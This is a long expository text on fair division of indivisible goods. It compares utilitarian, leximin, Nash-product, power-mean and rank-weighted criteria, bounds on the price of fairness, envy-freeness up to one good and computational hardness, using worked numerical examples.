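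The largest possible total utility is at most 3 times the total in any Pareto optimal allocation. Let the whole set be worth 1 to each of the two agents, and let y be the lower utility in the allocation with the largest total. That total is at most 1 + y. In any Pareto optimal allocation, some agent has at least y, since otherwise the allocation with the largest total would be better for both. Some agent also has at least 1/2, since otherwise both would gain by swapping. The total is therefore at least y and at least 1/2. Dividing 1 + y by the larger of these gives at most 3, with equality when y is 1/2.

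For n agents, the strong price is of order n². Suppose four agents share four goods, and each agent values the whole set at 100. Agent 1 values good 1 at 28 and the others at 24 each. Agents 2, 3 and 4 each value the good with their own number at 1 and the good numbered one lower at 99. If each agent gets the good with its own number, the total is 31. This allocation is Pareto optimal, because any improvement would have to give everyone exactly one good, and agent 1 would accept only good 1, so agent 2 would have to keep good 2, agent 3 good 3 and agent 4 good 4. Giving good 4 to agent 1 and goods 1, 2 and 3 to agents 2, 3 and 4 respectively would raise the total to 24 + 3 × 99 = 321.

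As the values become more extreme, the ratio in this family approaches n² − n + 1, which is 13 for four agents. The upper limit is n², because every Pareto optimal allocation has a total of at least 1/n. If every agent had less than 1/n, each would prefer someone else's bundle, and exchanging bundles round a loop would help everyone in it. When there are many agents, leximin guarantees a much larger share of the available total than Pareto optimality alone does, even though economists often call Pareto optimal allocations "efficient".

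### How far the minimum can fall

We can also measure the loss in the other direction, by dividing the highest possible minimum utility by the lowest utility when the sum is maximised. In the three-good example this ratio is only 5/4. *Egalitarian Price of Fairness for Indivisible Goods* (Celine, Dzulfikar and Koswara, 2024) proves that the ratio has no upper limit, even with two agents, three goods and normalised utilities.

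Suppose agent 1 values three goods at 50, 50 and 0, and agent 2 values them at 49, 49 and 2. Total utility is highest when agent 1 gets the first two goods and agent 2 gets the third, for utilities of (100, 2). Moving one of the first two goods to agent 2 changes the utilities to (50, 51), which lowers the total from 102 to 101 but raises the minimum from 2 to 50. If the values were 500, 500, 0 and 499, 499, 2, the same move would still lower the total by only 1 but would raise the minimum from 2 to 500.

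With two agents, maximising the minimum reduces the total by at most a third, but maximising the total can reduce the minimum almost to zero. An egalitarian can use this asymmetry to argue against a utilitarian who cares at all about the worst-off. It won't persuade someone who cares only about the total, because the minimum doesn't matter in itself to them.

With two agents, the minimum never falls from a positive number to 0. If an allocation with the largest total gave one agent 0, that total could be no more than the other agent's value for the whole set. This is possible only if both agents assign the same value to each good, and then every allocation has the same total, including the one with the best minimum. With three or more agents, the minimum can fall to 0, as in the four-agent example.

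Maximising the Nash product protects the minimum better, but only for two agents. Celine and colleagues show that, in the worst case for two agents, the best possible minimum is between 1.754 and 2 times the minimum this method gives. With three or more agents, this ratio has no limit. Suppose three agents each value a set of three goods at 30,000 in total, and agent 1 wants only good 1. Agent 2 values the goods at 9,700, 300 and 20,000, and agent 3 values them at 29,694, 6 and 300. Once agent 1 has good 1, giving good 2 to agent 2 and good 3 to agent 3 yields 300 each, with a product of 90,000. Swapping those two goods yields 20,000 for agent 2 and 6 for agent 3, with a product of 120,000. Maximising the product therefore leaves agent 3 with 6 instead of 300.

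### Bounds for other requirements

The price of fairness also lets us compare the welfare criteria with other fairness requirements. Researchers have most often studied envy-freeness up to one good (EF1), the test that Boehmer and Kreisel adapted. An allocation is EF1 if, whenever one agent envies another, removing some single good from the other's bundle would end the envy. In a balanced allocation, the numbers of goods that any two agents receive differ by at most one. Under round-robin, the agents take turns picking goods in a fixed order.

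The table combines Bei and colleagues' results on the total with Celine and colleagues' results on the minimum, and includes later improvements for EF1. Each entry is the worst-case factor by which the requirement reduces the total or the minimum.

| Requirement | Total, two agents | Total, n agents | Minimum, n agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sum | 1 | 1 | no limit |
| Maximin or leximin | 3/2 | order n | 1 |
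| Largest Nash product | between 27/23 and 5/4 | order n | no limit from three agents |
| EF1 | 8/7 | order √n | between n − 1 and 2n − 1 |
| Balanced | 4/3 | order √n | n |
| Round-robin | 2 | n | between n and 2n − 1 |

The 27/23 figure for the product comes from an example that we can write in whole numbers. Agent 1 values three goods at 14, 7 and 0, and agent 2 values them at 12, 3 and 6. Giving the first two goods to agent 1 yields (21, 6), while giving it only the first yields (14, 9). Both products are 126, so a tiny change in agent 2's values is enough for maximizing the product to select the second allocation, which has a total of 23 instead of 27.

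Bei and colleagues left a gap for EF1 with many agents, between order √n and order n. *Optimal Bounds on the Price of Fairness for Indivisible Goods* (2020) closed it by proving that √n is the correct order. An example with 100 agents and 100 goods shows where the square root comes from. Ten of the agents each value a different set of ten goods at 1/10 per good and all other goods at zero. The remaining 90 agents value every good at 1/100. Giving each good to the agent who values it most produces a total value of 10. Under EF1, each of the 90 must get at least one good, which leaves at most ten goods for the other ten agents, so the total is at most 90/100 + 10/10 = 1.9.

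Kyropoulou and Voudouris (2025), in *The Price of EF1 for Few Agents with Additive Ternary Valuations*, report that the two-agent price of EF1 is now also known to be exactly 8/7. They show that when a good can have only three possible values, one of them zero, the price falls to 12/11 for two agents and is between 1.2 and 1.256 for three.

In *The (Exact) Price of Cardinality for Indivisible Goods*, Lam, Li and Sun (2025) study the effect of giving each agent at most k of m goods. This limit reduces the largest total utility by a factor of at most ½(1 + √(1 + (m − 1)/k)), and examples reach this bound exactly for some values of m and k. Suppose four agents share four goods, with a limit of one each. Agent 1 values the first three goods at 1/3 each, and the other three agents value only the fourth, at 1. The largest total is 2 without the limit and 4/3 with it, a ratio of 3/2, which matches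 the bound. With n agents, the limit can also reduce the highest achievable utility of the worst-off agent by a factor of (m − n + 1)/k, or 1 if that is larger.

Under EFX, a stricter requirement than EF1, removing any single good from the envied bundle must end the envy. Lim, Neoh and Teh (2026), in *The Cost of EFX*, study cases with at most three more goods than agents. They find that EFX can reduce the total by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of agents. If we measure welfare by the Nash product, or by a measure that gives still more weight to the worse-off, the loss stays below a constant.

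These limits can disappear when some items are burdens. According to *Weighted Fair Division of Indivisible Mixed Manna* (2026), the price of EF1 for chores is 5/4 with two agents and unbounded with three or more. When there are both goods and chores, the price is unbounded even with two agents who agree on which items are goods and which are chores. In one family of examples, defined for every whole number k ≥ 2, the largest total is (k + 4)/3, but no EF1 allocation has a total above 5/3.

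All of these limits are worst cases. Examples that come close to them need carefully chosen values, and the typical loss from using a criterion may be much smaller.

### Goods worth 0 or 1

The conflict disappears if utilities are additive and each agent values each good at 0 or 1, even if the whole set is worth more to some agents than to others. An allocation then has the largest total exactly when every good that anybody wants goes to someone who wants it. These are also the only Pareto optimal allocations, because in any other allocation some good could move to an agent who wants it without hurting anyone.

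Suppose agent 1 wants all four goods and agent 2 wants only goods 1 and 2. The total is largest only if agent 1 gets goods 3 and 4, which leaves four of the 16 allocations.

| Goods 1 and 2 go to | Utility vector | Lowest utility | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| agent 1 | (4, 0) | 0 | 4 |
| one to each agent (two ways) | (3, 1) | 1 | 4 |
| agent 2 | (2, 2) | 2 | 4 |

The allocation (2, 2) has the largest sum and the largest minimum, so it Lorenz dominates all the others. We can reach it from (4, 0) by moving good 1 and then good 2 to agent 2. Each move leaves the total unchanged and narrows the gap between the agents.

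The general proof uses the same kind of move, but it may involve a chain of agents. One agent gives a good to a second who wants it, the second gives a good to a third who wants it, and so on. The agents in the middle gain one good and lose one, so only the first and last agents' utilities change. *Optimal Allocations under Strongly Pigou-Dalton Criteria* calls this a narrowing transfer if the agent who loses a unit starts at least two units ahead of the agent who gains one.

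Chains are necessary because agents who move one good at a time can get stuck, as three agents did earlier at (0, 1, 2). With a chain, agent 3 gives good 2 to agent 2 while agent 2 gives good 1 to agent 1, which produces (1, 1, 1).

We start from any allocation with the largest total and make narrowing transfers until no more are possible. Each one is a Pigou–Dalton transfer of utility, so it is a Lorenz improvement. There are finitely many allocations, so the process must stop. We still have to show that it always stops at the same ordered utility vector.

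Suppose allocations A and B both have the largest total, but leximin ranks B above A. For every good held by different agents in A and B, we draw an arrow from its holder in A to its holder in B. We can divide the arrows into loops, which change nobody's utility, and chains. Each chain starts at an agent who has fewer goods in B than in A and ends at an agent who has more.

Carrying out the chains one at a time turns A's utilities into B's, so at least one chain must produce an improvement under leximin. A chain does this only if the agent at its start is at least two units ahead of the agent at its end. If the lead is one unit, the two agents swap utilities, and if there is no lead, the gap grows. Agents at the start of chains only lose units, and agents at the end only gain them, so the lead must have been at least as large in A. The chain was therefore already available in A as a narrowing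 transfer, and the process would not have stopped at A.

Every stopping point is thus best under leximin among the allocations with the largest total, so all stopping points have the same ordered vector. This shared vector Lorenz dominates every other ordered vector with the largest total, because narrowing transfers can turn each of those vectors into it. No allocation with a smaller total does better, since each is Pareto dominated by one with the largest total.

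The winning allocation can be unequal. If agent 2 wanted only good 1, the process would stop at (3, 1), because agent 2 would want none of the goods agent 1 still had. There can also be several winning allocations, but *Optimal Allocations under Strongly Pigou-Dalton Criteria* shows that each agent's utility differs by at most one unit from one to another. For instance, when two agents both want all three available goods, the winners are (2, 1) and (1, 2).

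This agreement is valuable only if the zeros and ones are accurate. Suppose we asked the agents in the three-good example only which goods they want. Both would name all three, so every division that gives two goods to one agent and one to the other would count as optimal. In one of these divisions, the actual utilities are (6, 1). Its total is barely half the largest possible total, and its minimum is a fifth of the largest possible minimum.

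### How far the agreement extends

Babaioff and colleagues proved that the criteria also agree without additive utilities if each extra good adds 0 or 1 to an agent's utility and never adds more to a larger bundle. Benabbou, Chakraborty and colleagues independently reached closely related results in *Finding Fair and Efficient Allocations for Matroid Rank Valuations* (2020). In one of their applications, the agents are neighbourhoods and the goods are kindergarten places. A neighbourhood's utility is the number of its children who can get a suitable place, so an extra place adds 1 if it lets another child attend and 0 otherwise.

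Narrowing the gap between two agents still works in this setting because of a property that Benabbou and colleagues call transferability. If agent i prefers agent j's bundle to its own, then at least one good in j's bundle would raise i's utility. A good never adds more utility to a larger bundle than to a smaller one, so if no single good in j's bundle raised i's utility, adding all of them would not raise it either, and i could not prefer j's bundle.

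They show that the leximin allocations are exactly those that minimise the sum of squared utilities among allocations with the largest total utility. The same holds if the sum of squares is replaced by any other strictly convex function that treats the agents alike. These are also exactly the allocations with the largest Nash product, and they all satisfy EF1. Babaioff and colleagues observe that, for any utility functions, an allocation that Lorenz-dominates all the others also has the largest product.

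The agents' utilities must also be measured in the same unit. Suppose two agents divide four goods, each worth 1 to agent 1 and 3 to agent 2. The possible utility vectors are (4, 0), (3, 3), (2, 6), (1, 9) and (0, 12). The sum selects (0, 12), leximin selects (3, 3) and the Nash product selects (2, 6).

The two criteria can also conflict again when goods can take a third possible value, even if both agents value the whole set equally. In an example from Kyropoulou and Voudouris, scaled to whole numbers, agent 1 values four goods at 3, 3, 3 and 0, and agent 2 values them at 2, 2, 2 and 3. Maximizing the sum gives utilities of (9, 3), while under the egalitarian criterion one of the first three goods goes to agent 2 instead, which gives (6, 5).

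Small departures from 0 and 1 make little difference, however. Suppose utilities are additive and every good an agent wants is worth between 1 and 1.1 to it. If we treat these values as 1 and choose the best allocation, each agent's actual utility is between 1 and 1.1 times the number of wanted goods it holds. The total and the minimum are therefore both at least 1/1.1, or about 91 per cent, of their largest possible values.

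Even with values of exactly 0 and 1, the criteria agree only about the best allocation. Suppose three agents each want all 14 goods. The best division gives two agents five goods each and the third four. *Optimal Allocations under Strongly Pigou-Dalton Criteria* compares two worse ones with equal totals, (0, 5, 9) and (2, 2, 10). Leximin ranks (2, 2, 10) higher because its minimum is 2 instead of 0. (2, 2, 10) also has smaller gaps between pairs of agents, adding up to 16 instead of 18. But (0, 5, 9) is better by the sum of squares, where lower is better, with 106 instead of 108. Neither Lorenz dominates the other, because the partial sums are 0, 5, 14 and 2, 4, 14. Agents choosing between these two allocations would still need to decide how much priority to give the worst-off.

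## What do the product of utilities and other compromises choose?

A group that wants to give its worst-off agents some priority, but not absolute priority, needs a rule for weighing one agent's gain against another's loss. The best-known rules add powers of the utilities, multiply the utilities, or add them with larger weights for worse-off agents. All of these rules are compromises between maximizing the sum and maximizing the minimum, but they don't always choose the same allocation.

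### Adding powers of the utilities

We can raise each agent's utility to a power p and add the results to get a score. When p is 1, this is the ordinary sum. When p is between 0 and 1, an extra unit of utility adds more to the score when it goes to a worse-off agent, so the worse-off get some priority. The scores in the two-good example are as follows.

| p | (13, 0) | (9, 1) | (4, 4) | (0, 5) | Best |
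|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 10 | 8 | 5 | (13, 0) |
| 0.7 | 6.02 | 5.66 | 5.28 | 3.09 | (13, 0) |
| 0.6 | 4.66 | 4.74 | 4.59 | 2.63 | (9, 1) |
| 0.5 | 3.61 | 4 | 4 | 2.24 | (9, 1) and (4, 4) |
| 0.3 | 2.16 | 2.93 | 3.03 | 1.62 | (4, 4) |

At p = 0.6, for instance, 9 becomes about 3.74 and 1 stays at 1, so (9, 1) scores 4.74. It scores highest when p is between 1/2 and about 0.62. Above that range (13, 0) scores highest, and below it (4, 4) does. The upper limit is where 13ᵖ = 9ᵖ + 1, and the lower limit is exactly 1/2, where 9ᵖ + 1 = 2 × 4ᵖ.

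A small change to the utilities would remove the range of powers that selects (9, 1). If agent 1 valued a at 8 and still valued the pair at 13, giving each agent one good could yield (8, 1). This beats (13, 0) only when p is below about 0.56, and beats (4, 4) only when p is above about 0.69, so no power selects it. It is still Lorenz optimal, and another concave function selects it. If we cap each agent's utility at 8 and add the two, (8, 1) scores 9 and the other three allocations score 8, 8 and 5.

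When p is close to 0 and u is positive, uᵖ is close to 1 + p ln u. The score is then close to the number of agents with positive utility, plus p times the natural logarithm of the product of their utilities. For a small enough p, we therefore rank allocations by how many agents have positive utility, and break ties by the product of those agents' utilities.

When p is negative, uᵖ falls as u rises, so the smallest total is best. At p = −1, we add reciprocals. In Harsanyi's example, teaching the mathematician gives (90, 10) and training the other person gives (50, 11). Teaching has the larger sum and the larger product (900 against 550). But the reciprocals sum to about 0.1111 for teaching and 0.1109 for training, so p = −1 chooses training by a small margin.

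As p falls further, the term for the lowest utility outweighs all the others, and the ranking approaches leximin if every agent has positive utility. An agent with zero utility would make the total infinite. Lim and colleagues follow the standard convention and assign a welfare of 0 to all such allocations, so (13, 0) and (0, 5) tie for last, although leximin ranks (13, 0) higher.

Eckart, Psomas and Verma call the members of this family p-means in *On the Fairness of Normalized p-Means for Allocating Goods and Chores* (2024). They average the powers and take the p-th root, which doesn't affect the ranking. Engineers call the same family alpha fairness, with α = 1 − p. In *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization* (2021), α = 0 gives the sum, α = 1 the Nash product and α = ∞ maximin.

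### Multiplying the utilities

Like the minimum, the Nash product ranks (4, 4) above (9, 1) in the two-good example, with products of 16 and 9. In the three-good example, it gives the same ranking as the sum, because (9, 4) has a product of 36 and (5, 5) only 25. The power sums rank (5, 5) above (9, 4) only when p is below about −2.6.

Whether the product of utilities rises depends on the proportional change in each agent's utility. Moving from (9, 1) to (4, 4) multiplies agent 1's utility by 4/9 and agent 2's by 4, so the product grows by a factor of 16/9. Moving from (5, 5) to (9, 4) multiplies agent 1's utility by 9/5 and agent 2's by 4/5, so the product grows by a factor of 36/25.

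*Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* (2021) describes the product rule as favouring a transfer when one agent's percentage gain exceeds the other's percentage loss. This is accurate for small transfers but can fail for large ones, which indivisible goods often require. Moving from (4, 4) to (9, 1) raises agent 1's utility by 125 per cent and lowers agent 2's by 75 per cent, yet the product falls from 16 to 9.

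If every allocation leaves someone with zero utility, every product is 0 and the rule can't choose between them. In *The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare*, Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues (2019) first find a largest group of agents who can all have positive utility at once. They then maximise the product within that group and give the other agents nothing.

In the nine-allocation example, any two of the three agents can form such a group. Choosing agents 1 and 3 gives (5, 0, 6), where the product of those two agents' utilities is 30. Agents 2 and 3 would get (0, 4, 6), with a product of 24, and agents 1 and 2 would get (3, 4, 0), with a product of 12. The convention allows any of these groups, even though (5, 0, 6) Lorenz dominates the other two outcomes. Choosing the group with the largest product would select (5, 0, 6), as would maximizing a power sum with p just above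 0.

### Weighting by rank

With two agents, we can also give the worse-off agent's utility a weight of 1 and the better-off agent's a weight of w, between 0 and 1. Endriss's approximation to leximin has this form with a very small w.

| Utility vector | Score | w = 0.2 | w = 4/9 | w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (13, 0) | 13w | 2.6 | 5.78 | 9.1 |
| (9, 1) | 1 + 9w | 2.8 | 5 | 7.3 |
| (4, 4) | 4 + 4w | 4.8 | 5.78 | 6.8 |
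| (0, 5) | 5w | 1 | 2.22 | 3.5 |

The choice switches from (4, 4) to (13, 0) at w = 4/9, where 13w = 4 + 4w. The allocation (9, 1) is never chosen, because it scores at least as high as (13, 0) only when w is at most 1/4, and at least as high as (4, 4) only when w is at least 3/5.

Lesca and Perny show in *LP Solvable Models for Multiagent Fair Allocation Problems* that a rank-weighted score is always a weighted sum of the Lorenz partial sums. With two agents, it equals (1 − w) times the minimum plus w times the total. The allocations (13, 0) and (4, 4) have an average minimum of 2 and an average total of 10.5, both higher than the minimum of 1 and total of 10 for (9, 1). At least one of them therefore scores higher than (9, 1) for any w. Power sums are not averages of the minimum and the total, so they can select (9, 1).

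One set of rank weights comes from the Gini coefficient, a common measure of income inequality. For two agents, these weights are 3 and 1, which is the same as w = 1/3, and they select the same allocations as the Nash product in both examples. For three agents, they are 5, 3 and 1. Lesca and Perny describe three reviewers sharing conference papers. The assignment with the largest total utility gives them (14, 11, 7), and another gives them (10, 11, 10). The second assignment lowers the total from 32 to 31 but raises the Gini score from 82 to 91.

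The two families also fail different conditions. A theorem of Deschamps and Gevers implies that a moderate compromise can't be separable if the common zero of utility is arbitrary. Power sums are separable but need a fixed zero. Rank weights don't need one, since adding the same amount to everyone's utility raises every score equally, but they aren't separable. For example, with weights of 5, 3 and 1, (1, 3, 9) scores 23 and (1, 5, 5) scores 25. If agent 1 has 10 more units in both, the scores become 53 and 51, which reverses the ranking.

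### Envy-freeness up to one good

Much of the Nash product's prominence comes from a proof by Caragiannis and colleagues that, with additive utilities, every allocation that maximises the product is Pareto optimal and envy-free up to one good (EF1). Their paper won the Game Theory Society's 2024 Kalai Prize, an award for work that joins game theory and computer science (*The Kalai Prize 2024*, 2024).

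In the two-good example, an allocation is EF1 exactly when each agent gets one good. At (4, 4), agent 1 envies agent 2, but would not if a were removed from agent 2's bundle. At (13, 0), agent 2 would still envy agent 1 after either good was removed from agent 1's bundle.

Maximizing the sum can violate EF1 even when utilities are normalised. In an example from Caragiannis and colleagues, rewritten in whole numbers, agent 1 values three goods at 5, 5 and 0, and agent 2 values them at 4, 4 and 2. The largest sum comes from utilities of (10, 2), where agent 1 has the first two goods and agent 2 has only the third. This violates EF1 because, even after one of agent 1's goods is removed, agent 2 values the remaining one at 4, more than the 2 it has. Moving one of agent 1's goods to agent 2 gives (5, 6) and raises the product from 20 to 30.

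The general proof uses the same step. Suppose agent i would still envy agent j no matter which good we removed from j's bundle. Let i's utility be U and j's be V, and let i value j's bundle at E. Among j's goods that i values, choose the one with the lowest ratio of j's value to i's value, and let it be worth x to i and y to j.

- The ratio y/x is at most V/E, because a lowest ratio can't exceed the ratio of the totals.
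- U + x is less than E, because i still envies j after we remove the good.
- Multiplying these gives (y/x)(U + x) < V, or y(U + x) < xV.
- That is exactly the condition for (U + x)(V − y) to exceed UV.

Giving the good to i would therefore raise the product, so the original allocation could not have had the largest one.

Maximin fails the test too. Caragiannis and colleagues give an example with three agents and four goods, which we can scale so that each agent values the whole set at 30.

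| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 | Good 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 2 | 20 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Agent 3 | 0 | 6 | 12 | 12 |

Maximin gives good 2 to agent 3 and goods 3 and 4 to agent 2, for utilities of (30, 10, 6). Agent 3 values each of agent 2's goods at 12, so it would still envy agent 2 if one were removed. Maximizing the product of utilities instead gives agents 2 and 3 one of those goods each, for utilities of (30, 5, 18).

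Spliddit, a free website for dividing goods, adopted the Nash product in 2016. A user had complained that when three people valued each of five goods at 200 points, the previous method gave one person three goods and the others one each. Giving two people two goods each and the third person one leaves the total and minimum utility the same but raises the product from 24 million to 32 million.

### Why other rules fail the test

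In *A Characterization of Maximum Nash Welfare for Indivisible Goods*, Suksompong (2022) considered rules that apply an increasing function to each agent's utility and add the results. He proved that only the logarithm, which gives the same ranking as the product, guarantees EF1 whenever every agent can have positive utility. In *Extending the Characterization of Maximum Nash Welfare*, Yuen and Suksompong (2023) reached the same conclusion for any continuous function of the utilities that rises whenever one of them does.

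Celine, Suksompong and Yuen (2024) showed in *On the Fairness of Additive Welfarist Rules* that, even if all goods are identical, maximizing the product of utilities is the only additive welfarist rule that guarantees envy-freeness up to one good (EF1). For example, if two agents share four identical goods, each worth 1 to agent 1 and 9 to agent 2, only an even split is EF1.

| Goods for agent 1 | Utility vector | Sum | Sum of square roots | Product | Sum of reciprocals (lower is better) |
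|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 36) | 36 | 6 | 0 | infinite |
| 1 | (1, 27) | 28 | 6.20 | 27 | 1.04 |
| 2 | (2, 18) | 20 | 5.66 | 36 | 0.56 |
| 3 | (3, 9) | 12 | 4.73 | 27 | 0.44 |
| 4 | (4, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0 | infinite |

Square roots favour the agent with the larger numbers, and reciprocals favour the agent with the smaller ones. To avoid both errors, a rule must value an agent's move from k goods to k + 1 equally, whatever each good is worth to that agent. The logarithm has this property because, if each good is worth x, ln((k + 1)x) − ln(kx) = ln((k + 1)/k), which doesn't depend on x.

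In *Characterizing Maximum Nash Welfare*, Celine and colleagues prove that the product remains the only such rule even if the test is relaxed to let us remove any fixed number k of goods. The same holds if the test requires only that k more goods would bring each agent up to an equal share of its value for the whole set. If the agents in the table shared 2,000 of the same goods, adding square roots would give agent 1 only 200 of them. Agent 1 would need 800 more to reach an equal share, and with enough goods the shortfall would exceed any fixed k.

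These theorems cover only rules based solely on the agents' final utilities. Eckart and colleagues prove that, for two agents, maximising any p-mean with p ≤ 0 also guarantees EF1 if we first normalise the utilities. This doesn't contradict the theorems, because normalising uses each agent's value for the whole set. The guarantee no longer holds for three or more agents when p < 0.

EF1 is also a weak requirement. In the three-good example, (5, 5) is Pareto optimal and envy-free, but maximizing the product selects (9, 4), where agent 2 values its own good at 4 and agent 1's two goods at 6. This allocation fails EFX because removing good 2 from agent 1's bundle leaves good 1, which agent 2 values at 5.

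The test is weaker still when each good is worth more than all lower-ranked goods together. Aggarwal, Vaish and Yadav (2026), in *Easier, but Not Easy*, note that EF1 then requires only that each of the n agents get one of its n favourite goods. With five agents and goods worth 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 to one of them, giving that agent only the good worth 1 would meet the requirement for that agent.

*When Maximum Nash Welfare Becomes Strongly Fair* (Lin, Wu and Zhou, 2025) studies when maximizing the product of utilities gives a stronger fairness guarantee. If every good has one of the same two values for every agent, the allocation that maximizes the product is always EFX. If each agent has its own two values, every agent gets at least two thirds of what EFX requires. With three possible values, no fixed fraction is guaranteed. Leximin's guarantee is weaker even with two values, and it shrinks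 as the gap between them grows.

Caragiannis and colleagues accept that EF1 and Pareto optimality alone don't make an allocation fair. They defend the product by arguing that it gives intuitively fair results and also has both properties.

### Objections to the product

The product needs a fixed zero for each agent, which Nash took from the status quo. But the status quo may be unequal. If agent 1 already owned b and would keep it without an agreement, the status quo would be (4, 0). The products of the gains would then be 0 for (13, 0), 5 for (9, 1) and 0 for (4, 4), so agent 1 would get a and agent 2 would get b. When gains are measured from the status quo, the outcome is only as fair as the starting point. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) also expresses doubt about bargaining as a general argument for the product's fairness.

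Celine, Suksompong and Yuen object that the product avoids giving any agent zero utility, however much utility the others lose. In our four-agent example, which follows the same pattern as theirs, the product selects (10, 1, 1, 1) over (10, 0, 9, 10), and would do so even if agent 2's utility were a thousandth instead of 1. The second allocation is also Pareto optimal and EF1, so the theorem gives no reason to reject it. A defender can answer that a rule that ignores each agent's unit can't treat agent 2's gain as small, but this won't satisfy someone who thinks the units are comparable.

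Harmonic welfare, an alternative to the product, also guarantees EF1 when utilities are whole numbers. It gives an agent with utility u a score of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/u, and an agent with nothing a score of 0. The total is about 8.7 for (10, 0, 9, 10) and about 5.9 for (10, 1, 1, 1). However, this ranking depends on the unit. If we wrote the same values in hundredths, as 1,000, 900 and 100, the totals would be about 22.4 and 23.0, so the second allocation would score higher, as it does under the product.

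*Operational Research* (2023) points to another possible weakness, that more options can leave someone worse off. Suppose we add a good to the two-good example that is worth 2 to agent 2 and nothing to agent 1. If agent 2 gets it, the possible vectors are (13, 2), (9, 3), (4, 6) and (0, 7), with products of 26, 27, 24 and 0. The highest product is now at (9, 3), so adding the good lowers agent 2's utility from 4 to 3.

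Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining, which compares what each party concedes relative to its best outcome, addresses this weakness in some bargaining problems, but not here. If we measure each agent's utility as a share of its own best and maximise the smaller share, we still choose (9, 3), where the shares are 69 and 43 per cent, over (4, 6), where they are 31 and 86 per cent.

### Justifying a compromise

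A compromise rule needs a justification beyond lying between the sum and the minimum, since someone who rejects both may also reject compromises between them. The arguments for the product are the EF1 theorems, scale independence and Nash's bargaining axioms. *Operational Research* reports that researchers have also derived the whole alpha-fairness family from axioms, but this does not settle which member to use.

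Lara Buchak defends rank weights by arguing that people behind a veil of ignorance should be averse to risk. Nebel, in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, objects that this argument leads to choices that guarantee worse distributions. We can construct such a case with Gini weights of 3 and 1. Suppose a single coin toss gives two agents either (5, 5) or (21, 21) under the first option, and either (0, 16) or (16, 32) under the second. The first option gives the better distribution however the coin lands, scoring 20 against 16 or 84 against 80.

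Someone behind the veil faces four equally likely positions, for which the Gini weights are 7, 5, 3 and 1. The positions 5, 5, 21 and 21 score 144, while 0, 16, 16 and 32 score 160. The chooser therefore takes the second toss, even though it is certain to produce a worse distribution by the same kind of weighting. A defender could apply rank weights directly to final distributions, but would then need an argument for the weights that doesn't rely on the veil.

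We can also choose p by working backwards from particular cases. Someone who prefers (4, 4) to (9, 1) needs a p below 0.5. If they also prefer (10, 0, 9, 10) to (10, 1, 1, 1), they need a p above about 0.18, which rules out the Nash product. *A Parametric, Second-Order Cone Representable Model of Fairness for Decision-Making Problems* (2024) reports that the right value is often unclear in advance. People generally try several values and check whether the resulting allocations strike an acceptable balance.

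## How is each criterion's best allocation found?

To try several values of p, we have to find the best allocation again for each one. This is easy in a small example, because we can list every allocation once and apply any criterion to the list. But each extra good multiplies the length of the list by the number of agents. With two agents and 60 goods, there are more than a billion billion allocations, and a computer that checked a billion per second would need over 36 years. Larger problems need a method that doesn't list every allocation, and whether a fast one exists depends on the criterion.

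### The largest sum

When utilities are additive, we get the largest sum by giving each good to the agent who values it most. With two agents and 60 goods, this takes 60 comparisons. We can check a proposed allocation just as quickly, by looking for a good that another agent values more than its holder does.

The shortcut can fail when goods have synergies, as it did in the nine-allocation example. Bu and Tao (2026) point out in *Fair and Efficient Allocations* that with general utilities, even checking whether a given allocation has the largest sum can be hard.

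### Equal halves and the best minimum

Maximising the minimum utility is hard even with two agents who have the same additive utilities. *Fair, Efficient and Connected Allocations on Graphs* (2026) shows this using the Partition problem, which is to decide whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal totals. Suppose there is one good for each number, and both agents value the good at that number. If the numbers add up to 2B and one agent gets goods worth x, the other gets goods worth 2B − x. The minimum can therefore reach B only if the numbers can be split into two groups that each total B.

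- The numbers 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4 add up to 30. Since 8 + 7 = 6 + 5 + 4, the best minimum is 15.
- The numbers 10, 7, 7, 3 and 3 also add up to 30, but no group of them adds up to 15. The best minimum is 14, from 7 + 7 against 10 + 3 + 3.

Any method that finds the best minimum therefore also solves Partition. Computer scientists call a method fast if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Partition is one of the hardest problems in NP, the class of yes-or-no questions for which a fast method can check a proposed solution. A fast method for Partition would yield one for every problem in NP. Most researchers doubt that a fast method for Partition exists, though nobody has proved that it doesn't. Maximising the minimum is NP-hard, meaning that it is at least as hard as every problem in NP.

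The same argument covers every criterion that satisfies the strong Pigou–Dalton principle. All allocations in these examples have the same total, so a narrower gap is always better under these criteria. Leximin, the Nash product and the sum of square roots all select the most even split, which is also the only Lorenz optimal allocation. *Finding Fair and Efficient Allocations When Valuations Don't Add Up* credits papers from 2010 and 2013 with a similar argument. Every allocation is equally good under the utilitarian criterion, so there is nothing to solve.

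Partition is hard only when the numbers are large. If they are small, we can go through the goods one at a time and record which totals one agent could have so far. With 60 goods worth at most 100 each, there are at most 6,001 possible totals, however many allocations produce them. If the agents' values differ, we can record, for each possible utility of agent 1, the highest utility agent 2 can have. The finished table contains every Pareto optimal utility vector, so we can use it for any of the criteria.

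This method needs an entry for every combination of utilities, so it becomes impractical with many agents. *Approximation Algorithms for Max-Min Share Allocations of Indivisible Chores and Goods* (2016) shows that with many agents, small numbers no longer make the problem easy. Suppose N agents with identical values share 3N goods. Each good is worth more than W/4 and less than W/2, and together they are worth NW. Two goods are worth less than W and four are worth more, so everyone can have W only if the goods can be divided into N groups of three, each worth exactly W. Deciding whether such a division exists is NP-hard even when all the numbers are small.

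Finding an allocation with the largest sum can also require solving Partition if we add a fairness condition. Aziz, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Computing Welfare-Maximizing Fair Allocations of Indivisible Goods*, ask whether any allocation with the largest sum is also envy-free up to one good. They give a fast method for two agents but prove the question NP-complete for three. In their example, the largest sum gives Alice two goods that Bob and Chana each value at 4W. Bob and Chana share two goods worth 3W each to them, plus smaller goods worth 2W in total. After we remove one of Alice's goods, Bob and Chana must each have at least 4W to avoid envying her. They have only 8W between them, so they must split the smaller goods into halves of equal value.

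### Which restrictions help?

*Maximizing p-Mean Social Welfare in the High-Multiplicity Setting* (2026) proves that finding a maximin allocation remains NP-hard even when there are only three types of goods and all agents rank the types in the same order.

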